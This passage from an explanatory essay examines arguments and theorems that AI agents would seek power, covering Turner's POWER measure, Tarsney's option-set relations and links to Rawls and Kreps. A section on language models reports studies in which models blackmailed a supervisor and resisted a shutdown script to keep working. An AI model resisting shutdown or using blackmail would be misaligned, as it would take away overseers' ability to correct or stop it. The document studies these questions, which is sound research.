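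Suppose her liking for each world comes from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Let P(W) be the probability that an option leads to world W. Our uncertainty about the option's expected utility then has a standard deviation of σ√ΣP(W)². This is σ for an option that leads to one world for certain, about 0.71σ for a coin toss between two worlds, and 0.5σ for four equally likely worlds. All three options have the same average, but the certain one has the widest spread, so it is the most likely to be her favourite and also the most likely to be her least favourite.

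This gives Sia a small bias towards options that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration, she chooses the three available options with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The bias does not clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, since Sia cannot know in advance what she would then decide to do.

Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of decisions. One is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can have prize A or prize B, but can first adopt new desires that would make her choose A. Changing her desires leads to a single outcome, new desires and A, while keeping them lets her take whichever prize she now prefers. If the values she assigns to the three possible outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. This supports one item on Bostrom's list,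 goal-content integrity.

The other bias is towards options that lead to more choices later. If Sia sees a different prize on each of five days, and taking one ends the game, she will probably let the first prize go, because there is only one chance in five that it is her favourite. But this bias isn't a desire to survive. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. The bias makes her more likely to play Russian roulette.

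These biases are far too weak to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But Gallow's cases leave out actions that make later actions more effective, which are the kind Bostrom had in mind. Suppose Sia has a round dial with 200 positions, set to 0. On each of ten turns she can move it one position clockwise, one position anticlockwise, or not at all. On the first turn she can instead fit a gear, which makes each later move ten positions long. She wants to finish as near as possible to a target position, and we know only that all 200 are equally likely. Fitting the gear gets her nearer to 169 of the 200 targets and leaves her further from only 18.

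Any two final positions are still equally likely to suit her, as Gallow's result about pairs requires. But she will usually fit the gear first, because with it she can reach a position close to almost any target.

The example breaks only Gallow's third condition, because Sia values a position next to the target almost as much as the target itself. If every position had its own unrelated value, the gear would not help, since she can reach 19 positions with it and 21 without it. So the disagreement is about whether agents value similar outcomes similarly. They probably do with most goals that anyone would build into a machine. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would value 1,000 of them nearly as much as 1,001. This makes Goal Pursuit more plausible than Gallow suggests, but it doesn't establish the catastrophic claim, since fitting a gear harms nobody. Later theorems about power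 also depend on the probability assigned to each goal.

### Does having more always help?

Sharadin objects to an earlier step, the claim that acquiring resources "promotes", or helps with, nearly any goal. Suppose an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than doing nothing would. Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it as long as he doesn't pester the department. Doing nothing is the best thing he can do for his goal, but it can't promote the goal under this definition, because it is being compared with itself. Sharadin finds similar problems with two other baselines and concludes that an action promotes a goal only compared with a particular alternative, as in the gum example.

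Bostrom's claim then becomes two claims. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but Sharadin thinks this makes an AI dangerous only if it has no other choice, and that we could avoid the situation by giving every AI a basic income. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous, but it does not promote goals such as buying a stick of gum. (Sharadin compares the argument to one about a man called Brett, who would be more likely to achieve nearly any goal by eating people than by eating poison. This is no reason to avoid Brett.)

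The comparison with having nothing is harmless, but some of the danger returns when the AI can choose among many amounts instead of just two. If each increase makes its goal more likely, it will choose the largest amount, even when a moderate one is available. Whether extreme amounts are better than moderate ones depends on the AI's goals and on the drawbacks of getting more, so no definition of promotion can settle the question.

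Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips suggests that extreme amounts of resources are better more often than the gum example implies. If extra resources take no time or effort to get, an agent that maximises expected utility will use them to remove any remaining doubt that it has met its goal. But they usually do take time and effort. Someone who set out to make a million dollars before buying gum would not finish before the shop closed. Sharadin makes a similar point about open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. Having vast resources might help, but trying to get vast resources is harder than trying to get moderate ones, and can fail more disastrously. Bostrom expects the difficulty and risk to become tiny for a superintelligence with mature technology and no rivals. He may be right, but that is one special situation, and his thesis is about a wide range of them.

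Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. On this view, counting another grain promotes an agent's goal of counting all the sand on a beach, but acquiring money does not. The view rules out too much, because it implies that the stranger on the platform would not promote her goal of finding her brother by earning the fare to his town. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually accept that an action can also promote a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, which brings back the comparison between extreme and moderate amounts.

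### Language models and shutdown

Researchers have begun to test whether language models protect themselves without being told to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Current models can easily explain what is wrong with blackmail, so this result is a good reason not to rely on what GPT-4o said about tumours. However, Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, stresses that such results come from adversarial settings. Chin attributes the behaviour to systems pursuing goals when they have tools and are aware of their situation, not to a survival instinct.

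The most comprehensive test, according to Thorstad, is a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. (All three date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.)

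An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the researchers made clear that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

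The main confound is that the models had also been told to finish the problems. A model that disables the script may have adopted survival as a means to its goal, as Bostrom would predict, or it may be obeying one of two conflicting instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that they could eliminate the resistance in three leading models by explaining that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. This should have made a model that valued its own survival resist harder, but a model whose only goal was to get the problems solved might have had no reason to resist, since its replacement could solve them. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid the confound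 by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions.

Thorstad blames the problem in Schlatter's study largely on Grok 4. This is fair for the runs in which the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, but without that instruction all three resisted about nine times in ten. Thorstad also cautions, more convincingly, that this was one study of one task, and that the worst a model could do was carry on with its maths problems. The results therefore give some support to Goal Pursuit for self-preservation, but they don't test whether models would seek money or computing power, or how much harm they would accept to get it.

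## How is power defined mathematically as the ability to achieve many goals?

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with most possible goals would seek power, which experiments on thirteen language models cannot show. To do this, they needed to define power. Turner and colleagues define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it in a simplified world called a Markov decision process.

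### States, actions and rewards

In a Markov decision process, an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state, regardless of how the agent reached the current one. Backgammon against an opponent with a fixed strategy is an example, because a player choosing a move needs to know only the board position and her dice roll.

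A reward function describes the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. Rewards add up along the way, unlike the Cardiff traveller's utilities, which were for final outcomes. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy yields the largest expected total of discounted rewards.

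### The POWER formula

If we knew an agent's reward function, we could measure how well placed the agent is by the total that an optimal policy would collect. Usually we don't know it, so Turner and colleagues average over a goal distribution. With two adjustments, this average is their measure of power, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in, and γ is its discount rate.
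- R is a reward function drawn at random from the goal distribution, and R(s) is the reward it gives for being in s.
- V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, meaning the largest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent with the goal R can collect starting from s.
- E is an instruction to average over all the reward functions in the distribution, weighting each by its probability.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next, so that reward reflects no control over the future. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can never leave a state worth r. It collects r now, 0.9r at the next step, 0.81r at the one after, and so on, for a total of 10r. Subtracting the first reward leaves 9r, and multiplying by the fraction, which is 1/9, gives r. Without the fraction, the total would grow without limit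 as γ approached 1.

Now suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 0.5, the average of one draw. If it can instead move to either of two states and stay there, it will choose the better one, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. With k states to choose from, the best averages k/(k + 1), because k random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps of equal average size, and only one gap lies above the highest point. Three options therefore give a POWER of 0.75, and ten give about 0.91. Each additional option adds less than the one before, from 0.17 for the second to less than 0.01 for the tenth.

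POWER also reflects partial access. Suppose the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, but must return immediately after each visit. Its POWER is then about 0.58 when γ is close to 1. This is more than 0.5 but less than 2/3, because the agent can collect the second state's reward at most every other step.

Suppose next that the agent reaches a junction where one branch leads to a single final state and the other leads to a choice of three. If it cares only about where it ends up, it will take the larger branch three times in four, since each of the four final states is equally likely to be its favourite. The POWER of having three options is also 0.75, but this is a different quantity from how often the larger branch contains the best state. If the smaller branch had two final states, the POWER of the larger branch would still be 0.75, but the agent would take it only three times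 in five.

One action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Turner and colleagues use a small map to show that seeking POWER is not always the best thing to do. Going north leaves three final states open and leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4. Going north-east leaves only two of those three open and leads to a position with a POWER of 2/3. But north is a longer route to the two shared states, so it is the best first move for only a third of goals.

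An agent that doesn't know everything about its surroundings may not know the optimal policy. Some policy would have you pick the winning ticket in next week's lottery, yet nobody would say that you have the power to win it. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows of. In their example, there are five reachable final states, but two of them can each be reached only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5, one that has learned to reach three of the states scores 0.75, and one that knows everything scores 5/6. So an agent can gain power by learning, even if it stays where it is.

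POWER depends heavily on the goal distribution. If the only goal we think possible is to be in the shutdown state, then that state has the most POWER. So anyone who claims that staying switched on gives an agent more power in general, and not just for some favoured set of goals, has to define "in general".

### What "most goals" means

A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), explains the central argument using the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man is at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him at once, and if he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. We ignore the game's own scoring and suppose that some goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, which can be done in six ways.

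| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

For either goal that makes death the best ending, swapping the values of death and the cherry gives a goal that makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple gives one that makes the apple best. No two of these swaps produce the same goal, so going right is best for at least twice as many goals as death is. The argument works for any three different values.

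Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to Markov decision processes in general. They call the set of all rearrangements of a goal its orbit, and define the orbit of a goal distribution in the same way. One state has more POWER than another for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many members give more POWER to the first state as to the second. Members that give both states equal POWER don't count. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which the state with more options may tie but can never lose.

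The theorem requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping states in pairs can turn every option in the smaller set into one in the larger set. If so, the state with the larger set has at least as much POWER for most goal distributions. At a fork where each branch closes off the other, the action that leads to the larger set is also optimal at least as often for most of them. For agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, the copy need only cover the places where the agent could end up.

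Shutdown is an extreme case because a machine that is off stays off. It counts as a single final state, while a machine that stays on can usually reach many. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their long-run average reward would, for most goals, avoid being shut down. They caution that this kind of result doesn't rule out passing through a state. A robot whose goal doesn't specially favour the exact centre of a room will tend not to stay there for ever, but it may well cross it.

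*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also acknowledges that counting goals doesn't measure how likely they are. Every member of an orbit counts equally, even if some are far more likely than others to be the goal of a real machine. "Most" goals becomes a statement about probability only if we treat every rearrangement as equally likely, as in the junction example. The paper states that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and its suggestion that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture.

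### Resources, imperfect agents and training

An earlier model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), deals with resources directly. They divide the universe into regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and tries to maximize the sum. It can use resources in one region to produce more for use elsewhere, as someone might use energy to build solar panels that later generate more energy than they took to build. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that returns everything it uses, plus something extra, a "cheap lunch".

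"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves that an agent indifferent to a region never loses by investing resources there and getting at least as much back, provided it doesn't need the invested resources elsewhere in the meantime. If the proceeds would let the agent do better than it could without that region's resources, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. Caring about the region may not be enough to protect it. For example, if the best and worst states of the region where humans live differ by 5 units of value to the agent, and resources from that region would add 8 units elsewhere, every optimal strategy still extracts resources from it.

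Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources are "never detrimental" because having them can only add to what an agent is free to do. Rawls similarly argued that a larger share of primary goods cannot hurt because nobody has to accept it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are harsher about cooperation, concluding that a powerful agent would trade with humans only as long as it gained more by trading than by taking what they have. They concede that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial.

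These results all assume an agent that makes no mistakes. Turner and Tadepalli relax that assumption by considering any decision-maker with a setting that someone could change, such as the reward function used to train it. Suppose every setting that leads Pac-Man to the ghost can be rearranged in n ways that lead him elsewhere, and these rearrangements all produce different settings. Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many settings lead him away from the ghost as towards it. The condition is easy to meet. Even an agent that picks one of the three endings at random satisfies it, because it survives two times in three under every setting. The condition fails for an agent that heads for the ghost under every setting.

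Turner and Tadepalli call decision-makers that meet the condition retargetable, and suspect AI systems will meet it more fully as they become more useful. We want to be able to direct a general-purpose system at many different tasks. If they are right, the flexibility that makes an AI valuable also makes it power-seeking under most settings, though not necessarily under the settings its designers choose.

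Designers do not choose settings at random, and training is supposed to give a system goals they like. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine how much training helps. They consider only the goals that would have made the agent behave exactly as it did in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour was equally consistent with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

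Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states that it can visit repeatedly. The agent never saw these states during training, so we can swap their rewards and the goal will still fit the training. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit makes it better to stay on, because the agent can then collect the larger reward repeatedly. With n such states, at least n in every n + 1 of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with three states the proportion is at least three in four.

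The paper's main assumptions are that training gives the agent a goal, that this goal is chosen at random from all those that fit its training, that the agent cares a lot about the future, and that nothing it saw in training is reachable from the new situation. The last assumption is strong because it means training had no chance to reward or punish anything the agent might now do, so it is not surprising that training fails to make shutdown attractive.

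### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that none of this supports the claim that AI will disempower humanity. A shorter paper from 2026 develops three of the objections further.

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems concern the wrong thing. They show that AI systems would keep their options open and avoid being switched off, but not that they would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. An agent has more POWER when it is better placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to save the whales. An agent that most wants to be shut down could even use its power to shut itself down. The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares does involve taking resources, but the earlier paper points out that somebody has to decide how much the agent values each region. If a designer gave the human region a large weight, the agent would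 move resources into it. Thorstad adds that agents indifferent to humanity would obviously treat it badly, just as people who don't care about coffee beans grind them up every morning.

The most interesting objection concerns how states are counted. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. It can move freely inside but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the rest of its small world, so by the theorem, entering is optimal for most goals. If we accept this conclusion, we have an easy way to make AI harmless. If we instead say that a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, we can no longer predict what it will do by counting the states each choice leaves open. The argument that it will avoid shutdown relied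 on that count.

The POWER formula shows what went wrong. The best of three independent draws averages 0.75, but if a goal has to give three Dreamland states the same value, there is only one draw, and the average is 0.5. POWER therefore depends on how many options differ in ways that the agent's goal responds to. Gallow's random agent and the agent with the dial disagreed on this point in the previous section. A defender of the theorems can reply that the world outside shutdown contains many more differences of this kind than Dreamland does. That is plausible for most goals anyone would give a machine, but counting states can't establish it, because it is a judgement about goals.

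Thorstad's last objection is that knowing what an agent would do if its values were rearranged tells us little about the agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would produce a robber. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 creates many more criminal rearrangements, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to become a criminal. Similarly, a machine that values shutdown at 3 and its best alternative at 2 will shut down, however many rearrangements favour staying on. To conclude that such a machine was a lucky accident, we would need to know that its training could easily have produced one of those rearrangements instead.

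Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that without further information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking, but that we do know more, because designers usually try to specify a good one. Turner goes further in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes both papers, writing that, since most agent goals conflict with ours, the theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". This conclusion requires the extra assumption that the agents we build will have goals somewhat like a random sample, which Thorstad denies.

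Krakovna and Kramar have the best answer to Thorstad, since they rearrange only the values that training left open. Most people are taught not to rob old ladies but not what to do with the ability to copy themselves onto a million computers, so their good conduct in the street is weaker evidence of how they would use that ability. But Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the goal is chosen at random from those that fit the training, and people do not usually extend their values to new situations at random. How far AI systems do so is an empirical question, so we cannot answer it with these theorems.

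### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the idea while assuming less. Earlier theorems mostly depend on rewards that add up over time or on special features of the environment. Tarsney assumes only that an agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events and maximises expected utility over the final outcomes. The agent's goals are random, as described in the opening section.

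A situation gives an agent more power if it gives the agent a wider option set. Tarsney considers four meanings of "wider" and, for each, asks how likely a random agent is to choose a situation that gives it more power over one that gives it less. Under weak convergence, the agent is at least as likely to choose the first situation as the second. Under strict convergence it is more likely to, and under absolute convergence it is certain to.

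| Relation | When situation A gives more power than situation B | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers everything B offers, and something else | Strict |
| Interiority | A extends what B offers in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we rearrange the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we rearrange the outcomes | Strict |

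A ticket to Amsterdam or Bangkok includes the option offered by a ticket to Amsterdam alone. It gives strictly more power because the agent might prefer Bangkok, but it is not better for every agent, because one who likes Amsterdam best has no reason to favour either ticket.

To see how interiority differs, suppose the Cardiff traveller has to rely on unpredictable airlines. With little money, she has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the city she chooses and a 20 per cent chance of ending up in each of the other two. With more money, she can raise the first chance to 80 per cent and cut the others to 10 per cent each. She can also choose between plans by tossing a coin. Whatever chances she could arrange with little money, she can now improve them by moving a little probability from a city she likes less to one she likes more. This is true whichever city she likes best, so she is sure to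 want the money unless she is indifferent between all three.

All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power seem to fit this pattern. They improve the chances of success at whatever the agent decides to do, rather than just adding one new outcome to the list. Tarsney says that the fit involves "quite a bit of idealization", and the geometry shows how much. Interiority fails if the agent with fewer resources can already make some outcome certain, because more money can't improve that outcome's chances. A person buying gum with a dollar in her pocket is in this position. Interiority also fails if the agent can already rule some outcome out completely. So more money is useful to every agent that wants anything only if there is no outcome that an agent could guarantee or entirely prevent without it. In practice, more money often satisfies inclusion, or something close to it,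 but not interiority.

The permuted relations are meant for the more usual case, where each choice rules out some outcomes. They count the ability to bring about one set of outcomes as equal to the ability to bring about another of the same shape, which makes sense if we don't know which outcomes the agent wants. The ticket for Bangkok or Cardiff gives more power than the ticket for Amsterdam under permuted inclusion, because if we replace Amsterdam with Bangkok on the narrower ticket, the wider ticket includes it.

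A random agent is more likely to choose the two-city ticket, but Tarsney shows that permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one path gives the first of three outcomes a probability of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/6. The other path offers a choice between two lotteries. One gives the same three outcomes probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other gives them 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the first path's lottery into one of the second path's, so the second path offers a permuted copy of the first and an additional lottery. Both of the second path's lotteries are better than the first path's for agents who prefer the second outcome to the first, and worse for agents with the opposite preference. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is no more likely to choose the second path than the first.

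With permuted interiority, the larger set has some room to spare in every direction, so an agent is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power, even though the outcomes may be different. The agent may still choose the situation with less power if it strongly prefers something that only the smaller set contains. These relations leave many pairs of situations unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict the choices of random agents in this way.

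### Is the result trivial?

Gallow's complaint that some definitions make power trivially worth having might seem to apply here. Tarsney's proofs for inclusion and interiority are short, and they reduce to the observations that an agent cannot do worse with more options and that it will do better if it can improve on every option it had before.

Tarsney replies that the definition Gallow criticised refers to an agent's particular ends, whereas the definitions of inclusion and interiority do not. This matters for prediction, since we can tell that one option set contains another without knowing what the agent wants. The results also show that an agent may accept some risk to gain power. With the utilities from the opening section, 1 for Cardiff, 3/4 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam, the traveller's expected utility is 0.75 with little money and 0.875 with more. To get the extra money, she would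 therefore accept a risk of nearly one in seven of being sent straight to Amsterdam. With interiority, every random agent would accept some such risk, though for many it might be tiny.

Tarsney also replies that these simple relations cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list. Survival satisfies inclusion if an agent could produce the same result by staying alive and doing nothing as by dying. Free information satisfies at least the weak form of inclusion, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1966 that free information never has negative expected value, and people still find his theorem useful although information is almost never free.

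This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it leaves open whether a particular good enlarges an agent's option set. Survival satisfies inclusion only if a living agent can produce the same result as a dead one. If captors will release the other hostages only once one man is dead, he cannot get them released by staying alive and doing nothing. Money satisfies interiority only if having it doesn't attract thieves, taxes or envy that close off some of what its owner could do before. Hobbes made the same point about riches without generosity.

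## Do primary goods fit the same definition?

Tarsney's definitions apply to any agent, human or machine, as long as there are outcomes it could bring about and somebody who doesn't know what it wants. Rawls's original position meets these conditions, although the person who doesn't know what the agent wants is the agent herself.

### Translating Rawls

Rawls describes a rational person as someone who follows the plan that will satisfy more of her desires and is more likely to succeed, so his theory is fairly easy to restate in terms of options and goals.

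| Rawls | Options and goals |
|---|---|
| A party who does not know her conception of the good | An agent with an unknown final goal |
| The plans of life she may turn out to have | The possible goals, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| Her bundle of primary goods | g |
| Everything she could do with the bundle | O(g), the option set that the bundle opens |
| Her prospects under plan i | sᵢ(g), the best chance of success that anything in O(g) gives plan i |

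Treating a plan as something that either succeeds or fails is a simplification. A real plan of life contains many ends, and people achieve them to different degrees. The argument would be the same if we gave each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 for each plan and used expected utility instead of the chance of success.

We can tentatively call a good primary if having more of it never removes an option from the option set and, for most plans, adds an option better than any already in the set. In symbols, if g′ contains more of the good than g and the same amount of everything else, then O(g) ⊆ O(g′), and sᵢ(g′) > sᵢ(g) for most plans i.

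The part about never shrinking is the weak form of Tarsney's inclusion relation, which allows the two sets to be equal. The part about most plans is stronger than strict inclusion, which requires only that the larger set contain something new, but weaker than interiority, which would require an improvement for every plan.

### Three plans and two units of money

Suppose a party knows that she will be the stranger on the station platform, but not whether she will want to join the convent, open the bakery or look for her lost brother. She compares arriving with one unit of money, enough to live on for six months, and arriving with two.

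| Plan | Chance of success with one unit | Chance of success with two units |
|---|---|---|
| Join the convent | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Open a bakery | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Find her brother | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The second unit of money pays for a proper oven, or for fares to the towns where her brother might be living. It doesn't help her become a nun, because her one-in-ten chance of failing is the chance that the abbess will turn her away, and money has no effect on the abbess. But it doesn't hurt that plan either, and it helps with the other two. On these figures, money is a primary good under the proposed definition.

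Apart from details of timing, the average in the bottom row is her POWER when the three goals are equally likely. So in this example money meets the definition and also raises POWER. But the two results need different assumptions. To apply the definition, we need to know only whether money raises, lowers or doesn't change the chance of success under each plan. Its effect on the average also depends on the size of each change and on how likely each plan is.

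### Refusing what one does not want

The convent's figure stays at 0.9 only because the stranger can get rid of the second unit. If she can give it away at the station, she can still do anything she could have done with one unit, so her option set cannot shrink. Economists call this assumption free disposal, and Rawls makes it when he says that nobody has to accept a larger share.

Suppose instead that giving the money away takes a year of dealing with lawyers and relatives, and that the convent may fill its last place in the meantime. Her chance of becoming a nun then falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The average is now 0.6, still higher than the 0.53 she had with one unit, so the extra money helps her on average. But this case breaks Rawls's argument, which was that the party can safely ask for more whatever she turns out to want.

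The assumption is also less plausible for a whole society than for one traveller. A party chooses principles for everybody, so if she secures a higher minimum income, her neighbours receive it too. She can give away her own share, but this won't bring back the rents and prices of the poorer society. Hart's objection about liberty and Schwartz's about wealth both rely on this difference. O(g) depends on what everyone else has, but the definition holds that fixed.

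### Flexibility in economics

Economists had a formula for the value of keeping options open forty years before Turner and colleagues published theirs. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a set of options now and one item from it later, as diners do when they book a restaurant. If a diner knows what she will want, a menu is worth as much to her as the best dish on it, so a longer menu is better only if it has a better dish. Kreps wanted to allow for people who would rather have two menus combined than either alone.

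He assumed that a person can rank all menus consistently and never ranks one below a shorter menu that it contains. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu makes no difference to her, it will still make no difference after she has extended the menu in some other way. Kreps proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if she were using this formula:

V(M) = Σₛ max u(z, s)

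Here M is a menu and z is an item on it. Each s is a taste she might have by the time she chooses, and u(z, s) is the value z would have for her if she had that taste. For each taste, she takes the value of the item she would like best, and then she adds up these values.

Suppose there are two possible tastes, one that values Amsterdam at 1 and Bangkok at 0, and another that does the reverse. Added up over both tastes, a ticket to either city alone is worth 1, and a ticket to both is worth 2. If only one taste were possible, the ticket to both would be worth no more than the better single ticket.

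The POWER formula uses the same calculation, with goals in place of tastes. Turner and colleagues chose it as a definition, whereas Kreps derived it from the way a person ranks sets of options. If Rawls's party ranks her possible option sets as Kreps assumed, she is already behaving as if she were averaging over ends she might have.

However, it doesn't follow that she believes anything about how likely those ends are. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that theories of this kind cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs. A probability of 1/2 times a value of 1 equals a probability of 1/4 times a value of 2. Her choices show that the bakery matters to her ranking, but not whether she thinks she will probably be a baker or that baking would matter enormously to her if she were.

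In "A Note on Freedom and Flexibility" (1995), Kenneth Arrow, whose example of expensive wines Rawls borrowed, proposed that models like Kreps's could also serve as models of political freedom. Under this proposal, the freedom that a set of options gives someone is the value of the best option in it, averaged over the preferences she might turn out to have. An extra option therefore adds no freedom if she would not choose it under any of those preferences. The proposal also explains why someone might object to having a well-informed friend choose for her, since the friend must decide before the person herself knows exactly what she will want.

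Arrow's proposal applies the same formula to liberty as to money. Freedom of occupation, like the second unit of money, is valuable to the party because she might turn out to be a baker. This fits Rawls's original argument for primary goods well but his later argument less well, because a nun who is certain she will never leave the convent gets no flexibility from being allowed to take another job.

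In *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, Nehring distinguishes two reasons someone might prefer a larger set of options. The person might be uncertain about their future preferences, or might value freedom of choice for itself. The later Rawls relies on neither reason, since he bases the nun's need for the freedom on her being a citizen.

Kreps's assumption that a longer menu is never worse is also questionable. Someone who has just given up drinking may prefer a restaurant that serves only juice. She could ignore a wine list, but she doesn't trust herself to. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves in advance. Free disposal makes extra options safe for such people only if they can also trust themselves to discard what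 they don't want.

### Can the party average over her ends?

Rawls would not let the party calculate the averages in the example, because he assumes that the parties disregard any probability that rests only on what he calls the principle of insufficient reason. Pierre-Simon Laplace thought, for example, that if we draw from one of two urns with different mixtures of black and red balls, and have no idea which urn it is, we should treat each as equally likely. Rawls's parties disregard such probabilities because their agreement is final and affects their descendants, to whom they want to be able to justify it.

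Without this restriction, a party could assume that she was equally likely to be anyone in her society and average over all the lives she might lead. She would then choose the society with the highest average utility, and so adopt the utilitarian principle that Rawls most wanted to defeat. POWER is the same kind of average, but over the goals an agent might have rather than the people a party might be.

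Rawls also objects that such averages combine the values of people who want different things. Becoming a nun counts as a success in one row of the table and opening a bakery in another, but the future nun may see no value in a bakery. Rawls thinks that a party who adds the two together is reasoning as if she had no aims of her own. This is an objection to using the average as the party's reason for choosing. It is much less of a problem for a researcher measuring the power of an unknown machine, because she is not trying to work out which life would be good for her.

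Rawls instead considers the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome. In his example, each of three decisions has a different result in each of three circumstances, measured in hundreds of dollars. The first yields −7, 8 or 12, the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third −5, 6 or 8. The maximin rule selects the third, because losing $500 is better than losing $700 or $800. But if the circumstances are equally likely, the third decision has the lowest average, $300 compared with about $433 for each of the others.

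Rawls thinks maximin suits the original position because the parties don't know the probabilities, have little to gain beyond the minimum they can secure, and might otherwise end up in a situation they could not accept. He doesn't think maximin is a good rule in general.

### What survives without probabilities

Even without probabilities, the party can use dominance. One bundle dominates another if it is at least as good for every plan and better for at least one. Two units of money dominate one because the extra unit helps bakers and people who are searching for their brothers, and nuns can give it away. Rawls's argument that it is rational to ask for a larger share therefore needs no goal distribution. Tarsney's result for inclusion is similar, since it holds for any goal distribution that meets his conditions.

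Dominance alone would put far too much on the list of primary goods. Having a tuba, for example, dominates having none, because a few plans can't succeed without one and, if its owner can leave it behind, it can't make any plan less likely to succeed. By the same reasoning, every object that someone could use and that anyone can throw away would be a primary good.

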